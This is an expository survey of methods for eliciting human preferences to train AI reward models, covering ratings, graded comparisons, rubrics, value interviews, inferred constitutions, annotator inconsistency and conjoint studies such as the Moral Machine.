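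The list of qualities matters as much as the weights. A quality missing from the list has a weight of zero, so if annotators rated only accuracy and clarity, C would win under any weights that gave clarity some importance. Overlapping qualities, in contrast, give too much weight to what they share. With equal weights on the three qualities in the table, C beats A by 4.33 to 4.00. If the developer adds "caution", and annotators rate it exactly as they rate safety, A wins by 4.25 to 4.00 because safety now counts twice, even though the original ratings haven't changed. A developer also can't assume that a good quality rules out a bad one, since the raters in Ali and colleagues' study often found the same answer both emotionally aware and toxic.

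Separate scores for each quality also don't guarantee that training can change one quality without affecting the others. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) steered four language models toward or away from particular values and measured how the other values changed. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved toward security by almost the same amount, 0.07 and 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. An index of how closely all the values shifted together was 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.11 for DeepSeek. A developer who measured only the shift toward security would have missed this difference, though both index values are fairly low and the study concerned moral judgments rather than the quality of answers.

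### Ratings, grades and reasons on the same answers

The most direct comparison of these formats is *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then compared the two answers on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or rejected both, and wrote a justification. Three to five people judged most pairs. The team dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no preference on average, which left 6,766 for training.

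Ratings and comparisons captured partly different information. Annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each require picking the better of two answers.

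| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with a margin for strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with stronger preferences counted more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons ignoring strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with stronger preferences counted more | 93.7 |
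| Written reasons and choices | 88.1 |
| Choices only, in the same format as the written reasons | 90.0 |

The four extra qualities did not help. A model trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher, and it needed no weights because it produced a single score. The difference was only 0.6 points, or about 18 tasks if every task counted equally, and Wang and colleagues give no margin of error.

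Preference strength did help, but only with a method that multiplies the correction from each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" counts as much as three repeats of a "slightly better". The margin method described in the previous section added nothing when training started from scratch. The multiplying method gained 1.2 points over plain comparisons, and another point when the model had already learned from the helpfulness ratings. Plain comparisons added nothing to those ratings. Finally, pushing the trained model further in the direction it had already moved raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on October 1, 2024.

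Training on written reasons lowered the reward model's score. Models in this format compare both answers in text before naming a winner, which Wang and colleagues suspect is harder than scoring each answer separately. But when they trained the same kind of model to name the winner without giving reasons, its score rose from 88.1 to 90.0. They suggest that a model can infer why an answer is better more effectively than it can learn this from people's explanations. They also caution that a larger dataset or more structured explanations might change the result. Written reasons may still help people check the reward model's work.

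The benefit of recording strength almost disappeared when the team tuned a chatbot with DPO. The chatbot scored 52.8 on the Arena-Hard benchmark after training on plain comparisons and 52.9 after training on strength-weighted ones, with margins of error of about 3 points. It had scored 55.7 before tuning. The training algorithm made a far larger difference. Using the best reward model, the team reached 58.6 with PPO and 85.0 with REINFORCE.

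### Checklists for individual prompts

HelpSteer2 uses the same five qualities for every prompt, whether it asks about warfarin or requests a poem. A rubric, by contrast, is a checklist for a particular prompt or type of prompt. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) cites *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025), which uses rubrics to train models in areas where a program can't simply verify the answer.

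A rubric for the warfarin question might award five points for warning about serious bleeding, three for explaining what to do if it starts, and two for plain language. Answer A would then earn 8 points and answer C 7. Rubrics make it harder to overlook what matters for a specific question, if their author knows the subject. But each item is still a binary vote, and the points are still weights. If plain language earned four points instead of two, C would win by 9 to 8.

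Another language model often decides whether an answer meets each item. Clifford and colleagues argue that the written criteria are then only part of the rule, because different AI judges can apply them differently.

### What 1,500 people asked for

One way to choose which qualities people should rate is to ask the public an open question. PRISM asked its 1,500 participants to write two to five sentences instructing an AI how to behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. The most common was truthfulness, which 49% of participants asked for, followed by friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%).

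Most people who asked for truth just used words such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who said more had different ideas of what it required. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and fewer mentioned peer review or fact-checking. Some wanted unpopular or politically incorrect facts. Many also asked the AI to admit when it was unsure.

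Several of these requests are compatible, since an answer can both cite experts and admit uncertainty, but others conflict. One participant wanted "multiple worldviews" to have equal weight, which is hard to combine with following expert consensus on questions such as vaccine safety. In one PRISM conversation, a user regarded factually correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. A rating of "truthfulness" from 1 to 5 would hide this disagreement, because two annotators who both value truth highly could give the same answer a 5 and a 1.

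People disagreed more openly about other values. Of the 15% who mentioned how human-like an AI should be, 57% wanted it to seem human and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may discuss, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them. Some gave conditions, for example that the AI should sound human only if a user asks it to.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale go too far in arguing that binary comparisons cannot capture such conditions. Developers store each vote with its prompt, so a model could learn the exception from votes on prompts that ask for a human tone and votes on prompts that don't. But this takes many votes on suitable prompts, while the participant stated the exception in one sentence.

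Open answers also don't show how much weight people give each quality. Many participants wanted a truthful AI, and many wanted a warm one. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that making a model warmer made it less accurate, but the survey didn't make anyone choose between the two qualities. People may also fail to recognize the truthful answer. In a random sample of 50 conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found 12 answers with factual claims, and nine of these answers contained at least one error. In two conversations, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes.

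The percentages need careful interpretation because the answers, which averaged 40 words, show what came to mind first, and people may not mention qualities they take for granted. The 51% who didn't ask for truth weren't necessarily indifferent to it, especially since participants in the same dataset rated the importance of factuality at 89 out of 100. The participants were also all English-speaking crowdworkers. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), about half were under 35 and 65% were White.

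Sorting written answers into categories requires further judgment. When two people sorted the same sample of answers, their agreement was 0.49, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also asked a language model to build its own list of categories as it read. The list began well but got worse as the model read more answers, with categories that were too broad or repeated each other. When they gave a model a fixed list instead, it agreed with the human coders about as well as they agreed with each other, but it assigned participants more values than the main human coder did. A developer who relied on the model's summary could therefore train for wishes that people never expressed.

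### Interviews and the moral graph

An interviewer can ask what someone means by "truth" or "honesty". Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a GPT-4 chatbot to interview 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions that a user might ask an AI. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.

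The chatbot asked what an AI should consider when replying. If a participant answered with a slogan, it asked about choices the participant had made, or about someone they admired, and what that person had paid attention to. It then drafted an editable value card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The cards make a word such as "honesty" more specific. One honesty card is about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, and another is about noticing how the listener might misunderstand. Some participants began with statements such as "Abortion is murder", but 97% ended up with a card.

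Each participant then read three short stories, written by GPT-4, about fictional people who moved from one value to another. After each story, the participant answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person had become wiser. Each answer carries at most 1.6 bits. If a majority agreed that the second value was wiser in a given context, Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the result a moral graph, and it had 85 values and 100 arrows.

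Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. A value ranks higher when more arrows point to it, especially if those arrows come from highly ranked values. If some participants judge value 2 wiser than value 1, and others judge value 3 wiser than value 2, both sets of votes raise value 3's score. In the abortion case, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among people who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more votes came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. They take this as a sign that the graph can be used to identify expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one value on one question.

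Participants liked the process. When they saw their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values.

The greatest weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories used in the vote to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A "yes" could therefore mean that the participant endorsed the value or only found the story persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave measuring it to later work. They also hadn't yet shown that people would prefer a chatbot trained on the graph. The process took a typical participant 15 minutes, enough time to cast many ordinary votes.

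### Guessing the reasons behind votes

Developers already have large collections of votes, and a language model can try to infer the reasons behind them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) shows a language model pairs of answers and asks for principles that could explain each choice, such as "prefer the answer that warns of serious risks". It groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests those against the votes and discards the ones that perform badly. The remaining list, or constitution, is good if an AI judge using it makes the same choices as the original annotators.

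*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that the guessed principles were often too closely tailored to the one example they came from, and that weak principles could displace better ones later in the process.

Even a good list of principles doesn't settle how to combine them. A principle about serious risks favors answer A, while one about plain language favors answer C. Clifford and colleagues had a language model apply each principle to each pair and either vote for one answer or mark the principle as not applicable. They then compared counting these votes with giving an AI judge the whole list and letting it choose. Across three datasets and six sets of models, the two methods agreed only 73% of the time. On new pairs, the AI judge matched 64.5% of human choices and the vote count matched 60.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

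Clifford and colleagues improved the list by discarding weak principles early and rewriting vague ones. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78%, and the vote count nearly matched the AI judge, with 64.6% against 65.5%. They conclude that part of the judge's earlier lead came from its unstated preferences, which filled gaps in the text. Models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they favored the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when one model was asked twice.

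Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*, look for a wider range of reasons by having AI personas debate each comparison and then deriving principles from their arguments. On two benchmarks of creative tasks, this predicted people's preferences better on average than earlier principle-based methods. Language models also preferred the resulting constitutions. But the personas' arguments are still guesses about why the annotators made their choices, and a language model's approval can't confirm them.

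People's judgments of inferred principles depend on whether they see the principles one at a time or as whole constitutions. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares principles from Inverse Constitutional AI with those from a method that draws on people's reasons and values. When participants rated the principles one at a time, they had no significant preference for either set. Factuality was important when they chose between whole constitutions, but ranked only tenth of 20 when they rated principles separately.

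### When reasons and ratings don't match choices

Even annotators' own reasons may be wrong, as decades of psychological research reviewed by Chen and colleagues suggest. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have limited insight into what causes their judgments and often give a plausible theory of what should have mattered. In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people explained choices they had not made. HelpSteer2-Preference's annotators wrote reasons to justify their choices, and some of those reasons may have been invented in a similar way, which could help explain why they were poor training data.

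Ratings on separate qualities have a related problem called the halo effect, in which a general impression influences each specific rating. An annotator who enjoys answer C's friendly tone may also rate it higher for accuracy. All three ratings can then reflect the same overall opinion, and no choice of weights will separate the qualities.

In PRISM, participants often rewarded features that the survey did not ask about. Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 answers from 1,396 participants. Ratings were related to length, formatting and the language of refusals at least as strongly as to text measures of the qualities in the survey. People who gave a quality high priority favored answers from models that other participants saw as strong on that quality, but not answers that scored higher on its text measure. This suggests that stated priorities reflect how people perceive answers, though the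 text measures may also be poor stand-ins for qualities such as creativity.

Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. Participants whose written feedback asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Their stated priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this lower weight. Participants typically had only six conversations each, and tailoring predictions to each person improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. A better model of everyone's choices together improved it by 1.11 points.

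## Whether finer answers carry signal or noise

Graded comparisons help only if the grades are at least partly accurate. If annotators choose between "slightly better" and "much better" mostly at random, the grades add noise to their votes, and a developer may do better to discard the grades and keep only the votes.

### When dropping the grades helps

In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove that this can happen. In their model, annotators compare two items many times, and the developer adds up the answers to find the better item. With grades, "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 2, and the score is negative when the annotator prefers the second item. Without grades, every answer counts as 1 or −1.

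Suppose the better item wins 70% of the time, and annotators use each grade half the time. The signal-to-noise ratio is the average answer squared, divided by the variance (how widely the answers scatter).

| | Average answer | Variance | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With grades | 0.6 | 2.14 | 0.168 |
| Without grades | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.190 |

The grades raise the average by half but more than double the variance. With many comparisons, the chance of finding the better item depends on the squared average divided by the variance, multiplied by the number of comparisons. The developer would therefore need about 13% more graded comparisons than plain votes to be equally sure of the result.

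Xu and colleagues' general formula for the ratio is

d² / (1/G + 1 − d²),

where d is the share of wins minus the share of losses, here 0.4, and G is the signal-to-noise ratio of the grades alone, here 1.5² / 0.25 = 9. If everyone always used the same grade, 1/G would be zero and the formula would give the ratio for plain votes. Any variation in the grades lowers it, and a longer scale leaves more room for variation. The worst pattern on a scale with ten grades is for ten answers in 11 to use the lowest grade and the other one to use the highest. A single top grade can then cancel ten votes for the other item, and the developer needs 3.4 times as many graded comparisons as votes.

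Xu and colleagues extend the result to rankings of any number of items. As comparisons accumulate, the error of the plain count falls exponentially faster than that of the graded count. With few comparisons, the graded count can still have the lower error, partly because plain votes tie more often and the proof treats a tie as a failure.

### What the theorem assumes

The model assumes that the grade has nothing to do with the size of the gap. Once an annotator has picked an answer, they are as likely to call it "much better" for a tidier layout as for a correct warning about warfarin, and as likely to do so when they have picked the wrong answer as when they have picked the right one. The grades therefore contain no information about the items, and the theorem shows how much harm adding them up does. A developer who fitted the full model instead of using a simple count would ignore the grades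 and lose nothing by having collected them.

Xu and colleagues also apply the model to sports, where the assumption is hard to believe because it implies that a winning basketball team is as likely to win by 42 points against an equal opponent as against the worst team in the league. They found that large margins were rarer than small ones in basketball scores, film ratings and an AI system's ratings of chatbot answers. But this doesn't test whether large margins become more common as the gap between the items grows.

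Even a weak link between grades and gaps reverses the result. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a larger gap makes strong grades more likely. In a simple version with the same two grades and 70% win rate, annotators say "much better" 57% of the time when they pick the better item and 43% when they pick the worse one. The ratio with grades is then 0.210, higher than the 0.190 for votes alone. If annotators use each grade half the time overall, the two ratios are equal at about 52% and 45%.

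In these examples, the grades change the number of comparisons needed to find the better item by only 10–15% in either direction. But critics of binary votes mainly want grades to learn how much better an item is. The hospital and the publisher in the earlier example agreed on which answer was better for every prompt, so a more reliable ranking of each pair would not have helped the developer choose a model for them.

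The same distinction affects Xu and colleagues' test on real film ratings from the website MovieLens. For each pair of popular films, they used 70% of the viewers who had rated the two films differently to predict which film the remaining 30% rated higher. Counting wins predicted this more accurately than adding up the differences in ratings. But the test favors counting wins, because it scores only the direction of each viewer's preference. Suppose 60% of viewers give film A one star more than film B, while 40% give B three stars more than A. Counting wins picks A, which is right for 60% of new viewers. Adding up the differences picks B, which is right for only 40%, even though B has the higher average rating.

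### Whether other annotators agree with strong judgments

If grades carry information, another annotator should be more likely to agree with a strong judgment than with a weak one. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, using HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2. They set aside one annotator's judgment at a time and kept the cases where all the others preferred the same answer. They then averaged the strength of the others' judgments on a scale from 1 to 3 and checked whether the set-aside judgment agreed.

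| Average strength of the other judgments | Judgments checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher for the strongest judgments than for the weakest, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 4.3 points. Perfect agreement is suspicious, however, and may result from how the dataset was filtered. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had three to five people judge each pair, kept the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2.

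If "disagreement" means the distance between the highest and lowest scores, the filter guarantees the 100% results. If two annotators prefer answer A with strengths of 3 and 1, anyone who preferred B would have a score of −1 or lower, at least 4 points from the 3, so the creators would have dropped the pair. The filter allows a dissenting score only when it is a −1 against two scores of 1, and that case belongs in the first row of the table.

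The audit therefore can't show how often people disagree with strong judgments in unfiltered data. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that the researchers and their contractor filtered out about half of all annotations for the earlier dataset.

Khorasani and colleagues also point out that the audit doesn't show that "much better" is any particular multiple of "slightly better", and that it can't distinguish a large gap in value from a small gap that is easy to see. The spelling fix and the safety fix would both pass this test.

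They also trained chatbots with DPO, using the grades as margins. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat one trained on plain votes on 54.8% of 800 prompts (confidence interval 51.4% to 58.2%), as judged by a reward model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.6%, indistinguishable from no benefit. Correcting for answer length raised the larger model's win rate to 56.6%. The win rate rose to 65.3% when the method also learned to apply the margins more sharply on some prompts than on others. This may be because the same grade is more reliable on some prompts than on others, but Khorasani and colleagues warn that the learned adjustment may reflect other kinds of error.

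### Asking the same person again

A retest avoids the problem of filtering by measuring whether people make the same choices twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. Only one answer in each pair drew on notes about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

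They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated 34 of 46 "much better" choices (73.9%) and 17 of 29 "slightly better" choices (58.6%). We would expect this pattern if grades carry information, but the sample is too small to establish it. Even if all 75 choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates would run from about −7 to 37 percentage points. Choices by the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

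Answers with a low repeat rate can still carry information about what a person prefers. Suppose each answer matches the person's usual preference with probability r, independently on the two occasions, and nobody switches to "about the same". The two answers then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². The 73.9% repeat rate for "much better" implies that about 85% of those answers match the usual preference, and the 58.6% rate for "slightly better" implies that about 71% do.

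Still, the researchers left out the weaker answers when they tested a reward model on the data, keeping 291 of the 673 judgments in which participants had picked a side. A developer could instead keep every answer and give the weaker ones less weight, as the most successful training method in *HelpSteer2-Preference* did.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

When someone changes their answer on a retest, the change can't show whether they have a weak preference or none at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out which before deciding how to combine people's answers.

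Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same questions months apart, their answers on several political issues were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no view and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results greatly.

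In other cases, people have relevant values but form a preference only when asked, based on whatever is on their mind. They respond differently to a treatment with a "90% survival rate" than to one with an equivalent "10% mortality rate". Annotators can also interpret the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive or practical. Each person may give the same answer every time, so asking again would not reveal that they are judging different things.

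The distinction matters for methods that infer strength of preference from inconsistent choices. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts because different considerations come to mind, the developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But someone with no preference could produce the same figure by tending to pick whichever answer appears first. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend repeating some questions, rewording others and reversing the order of the answers.

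They looked for inconsistencies in two datasets that use 100-point scales, PRISM and PluriHarms (in which people rate how harmful a prompt is). In PRISM, they found 44 cases where someone scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One participant scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

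Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these figures don't show how common either problem is. They also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it's unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes.

PluriHarms includes differently worded versions of the same request, such as two requests for help with running a nuclear reactor unsafely. Across three such pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The average rating for the reactor request was 80 with one wording and 65 with the other, and one person rated the two versions 100 and 0.

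The overall rates of inconsistency are less reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues count any difference of at least 15 points between similar prompts as inconsistent, which gives a rate of 36% for PluriHarms. But four of the seven pairs behind this figure differ in ways that ought to change the rating. In one pair, the first prompt is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it holds on its pupils, so someone who noticed the difference would count as inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper reports 20% in its main text and 55% in an appendix at the same similarity threshold.

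All of this evidence comes from fine-grained ratings, so it is a stronger argument against 100-point scales than against votes. Someone might score two answers 87 and 60 in a generous mood, then 54 and 30 in a strict one, but choose the same answer both times.

### What a consistency filter removes

The paper reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict of harmful or not harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. Language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers measured how much each person's ratings varied between prompts on the same theme, compared with a baseline for that person.

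Varied ratings can be a sign of careful judgment. Suppose annotators rate five prompts about self-harm for harmfulness, ranging from a request for a helpline number to a request for dangerous instructions. One annotator rates all five between 90 and 95 because the topic is alarming. Another rates them 5, 20, 50, 90 and 95 according to what each prompt asks for. A filter that keeps annotators whose ratings vary little would keep the first and might remove the second. If it did, the remaining ratings would classify the helpline request as harmful.

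This could explain why the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the same pattern as evidence that inconsistent answers bias the results toward leniency. Both explanations fit, and repeated ratings of identical prompts would help distinguish them. Some of the 18.6% of verdicts that flipped might also have done so no matter which annotators the researchers removed, since a majority based on few ratings can be narrow. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

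### When choices and prices disagree

People can also contradict themselves when the format of the question changes. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose one item over another but put a higher number on the item they rejected. In a typical case, two bets have the same average payoff, such as a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90, and many people choose the first but name a higher price for the second.

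A common explanation is that asking for a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while asking for a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. The overweighting of small probabilities that Shubatt and Yang observed would also raise the price of the second bet.

The same thing could happen with chatbot answers. An annotator who sees the two warfarin answers side by side may notice that the friendly one leaves out what to do about bleeding, and choose the stiff but complete one. If the same annotator rates each answer alone, they may miss the omission and score the friendly answer higher. Hiring more annotators would not resolve the conflict if most of them reverse their preference in the same way.

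Chatbot users normally see one answer at a time, which is a reason to ask for separate ratings. But someone who reads only the friendly answer can't see what the other answer would have told them, so there is also a reason to ask for comparisons.

### How people use rating scales

Separate ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale. A strict annotator who sees only answer A might rate it 3 out of 5, while a generous annotator who sees only answer B rates it 4. B then has the higher rating, even if both annotators would prefer A if they compared the two.

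Some people rate nearly everything close to the midpoint, which makes large differences look small. Others use only the two ends of the scale, so their ratings carry no more information than yes-or-no votes. If people give every good answer the top score, the ratings can't separate good answers from excellent ones, a problem that Fageot and colleagues call saturation.

An annotator's standards can also drift over a long session. If the annotator becomes more generous and one model's answers all come at the end, that model will get higher scores than it should.

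Votes largely avoid these problems, because strictness and drift affect both answers. Graded comparisons avoid only some of them. An annotator's generosity still cancels out, but one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

A developer can show answers in random order, so that drift in the ratings becomes ordinary noise, and repeat a few answers to detect the drift. Subtracting each annotator's average score removes differences in strictness, but only if each annotator rates many answers and the average quality of those answers is similar across annotators. Otherwise, an annotator who happened to see mostly excellent answers would look generous, and the correction would wrongly lower those answers' scores.

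### Dividing a budget between ratings and comparisons

Comparisons are more robust than ratings, which are easily distorted, but they take longer because the annotator has to read two answers. Fageot and colleagues suggest collecting both. Their method treats each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, so a favorable rating counts as a win over that item. It estimates the imaginary item's score along with all the others, which puts ratings and comparisons on a single scale.

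Comparisons are particularly useful for telling the best items apart. Suppose two answers score 5 and 7 points above the neutral item, and annotators can only approve or disapprove. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators approve the first answer 99.3% of the time and the second 99.9%. The developer would need about 900 ratings of each answer for the difference to reach two standard errors. In a direct comparison, the better answer wins 88% of the time, so ten votes would give it a majority more than 99% of the time.

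In simulations with 100 items, Fageot and colleagues tested different ways of dividing a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons. When a rating and a comparison used the same amount of the budget and the simulation picked items at random, using the budget for ratings, comparisons or an even mix made little difference, though comparisons had a slight edge.

A mix of ratings and comparisons did better than either format alone under conditions that Fageot and colleagues consider realistic. They assumed that a comparison costs three or eight times as much as a rating, gave a few items much higher scores than the rest, and judged the results mainly on those top items. The simulation collected ratings first, then focused the comparisons on the highly rated items. In one version, the correlation between estimated and true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to more than 0.9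 with a mix. It stayed close to 0.9 whether comparisons received 10% of the budget or 90%. A developer who already collects one format might therefore gain a lot by adding a small amount of the other.

Part of this gain may come from choosing better pairs. The simulation picked pairs at random when the whole budget went to comparisons, because it had no ratings to show which items were worth comparing. A developer could also use early comparisons to choose later ones.

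Unlike real annotators, the simulated ones all used the same scale, and their standards never drifted. Real ratings would probably be less informative, so relying on ratings alone would be riskier. The simulations also used far more labels than most developers could collect. In the version where the correlation passed 0.9, each item received between 100 and 900 ratings, while most answers in a preference dataset receive only a few judgments. Mixing helped even with budgets of only five to 15 ratings per item, but the largest gains came with larger budgets.

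## Surveys that make people trade one good against another

Market researchers have used conjoint analysis for decades to infer how much of one quality people would give up for another. People choose between options that differ in several features at once, and researchers infer the tradeoffs from those choices. Ratings and stated priorities don't reveal these tradeoffs.

### How conjoint analysis works

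Suppose a hospital wants to know what patients want from a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The researchers go through five steps:

1. They choose the features to study and a few levels of each. Here the features are accuracy (80%, 85% or 90% of answers correct), data retention (the company keeps conversations for a year or keeps nothing) and speed (a reply takes two seconds or ten).
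2. They build profiles. Each profile describes a whole chatbot, with a randomly picked level of every feature.
3. They show each patient perhaps ten pairs of profiles and ask which chatbot the patient would rather use.
4. They fit a conditional logit model to the choices. The model estimates a part-worth for each feature level, which is its contribution to the value of the whole option. Adding up a profile's part-worths gives its value, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two values into the probability of each choice.
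5. They divide one part-worth by another to get an exchange rate.

Suppose the model estimates that ten points of accuracy are worth 0.9 and that not retaining data is worth 0.6. Each point of accuracy is then worth 0.09, so not retaining data is worth 0.6 / 0.09, or about 6.7 points of accuracy. A chatbot that is 90% accurate and keeps conversations scores 0.3 higher than an equally fast one that is 80% accurate and keeps nothing. The formula predicts that patients will choose the more accurate one 57% of the time.

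Because the levels are assigned at random, chatbots that keep no data are no faster or more accurate on average than the others. If patients choose them more often, data retention is the reason. The researchers also need few answers, because although the 12 possible chatbots form 66 pairs, there are only three numbers to estimate if every point of accuracy counts equally.

Each answer is still a binary vote. The extra information comes from how the options are designed, as in the hospital's choice between one medical fix and two style fixes.

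Exchange rates also avoid one weakness of scores, which mix up how much people care with how reliably they answer. If patients answered more carelessly, both part-worths might shrink by half, to 0.45 and 0.3. The more accurate chatbot would then win only 54% of the time, but having no retention would still be worth 6.7 points of accuracy. The exchange rate stays the same only if carelessness shrinks every part-worth by the same proportion.

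Many researchers instead report the average marginal component effect, which is the change in the chance that people choose a profile when one feature changes, averaged over everything else in the survey. If the hospital offered only two accuracy levels, 80% and 90%, and left out speed, the part-worths above would produce average effects of about 20 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for data retention.

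### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest such study of machine behavior. Millions of people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions about what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash, using a website that went online in 2016.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw a car with failed brakes that could either stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another. In each session, they judged 13 such crashes by clicking on the outcome they preferred. The website drew 12 of these from about 26 million possibilities, with two crashes focused on each of six features of the characters: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. It also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians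 were crossing legally.

Visitors most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than elderly ones, so visitors spared the young group about three times out of four. They also favored women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, but by smaller margins.

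Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices, and no group leaned the opposite way from the rest on any feature. Choices differed more between countries, which Awad and colleagues sorted into three clusters, 130 countries in all. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

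The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. Visitors also knew exactly who would die in each crash, which is unrealistic. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of the debate, describes research on crashes with risky and uncertain outcomes. It found that people wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not that did the most good.

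People's answers also depend on the role they imagine themselves in. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, found strong differences between people who answered as passengers, pedestrians and observers. Participants tended to protect themselves even when another action would clearly save more lives, but less so as more lives were at stake.

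### Adding the option of equal treatment

The Moral Machine made visitors choose which group to save, so they had no way to say that a car should ignore sex or age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to test whether this mattered. Half of them had to choose between two groups, as on the website. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

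When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

Both results can be true of the same people, because someone who thinks a car should ignore sex may still slightly favor saving women when forced to choose.

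In a reply printed with the comment, the Moral Machine team objected that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray had used a more neutral third option in a second study, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex.

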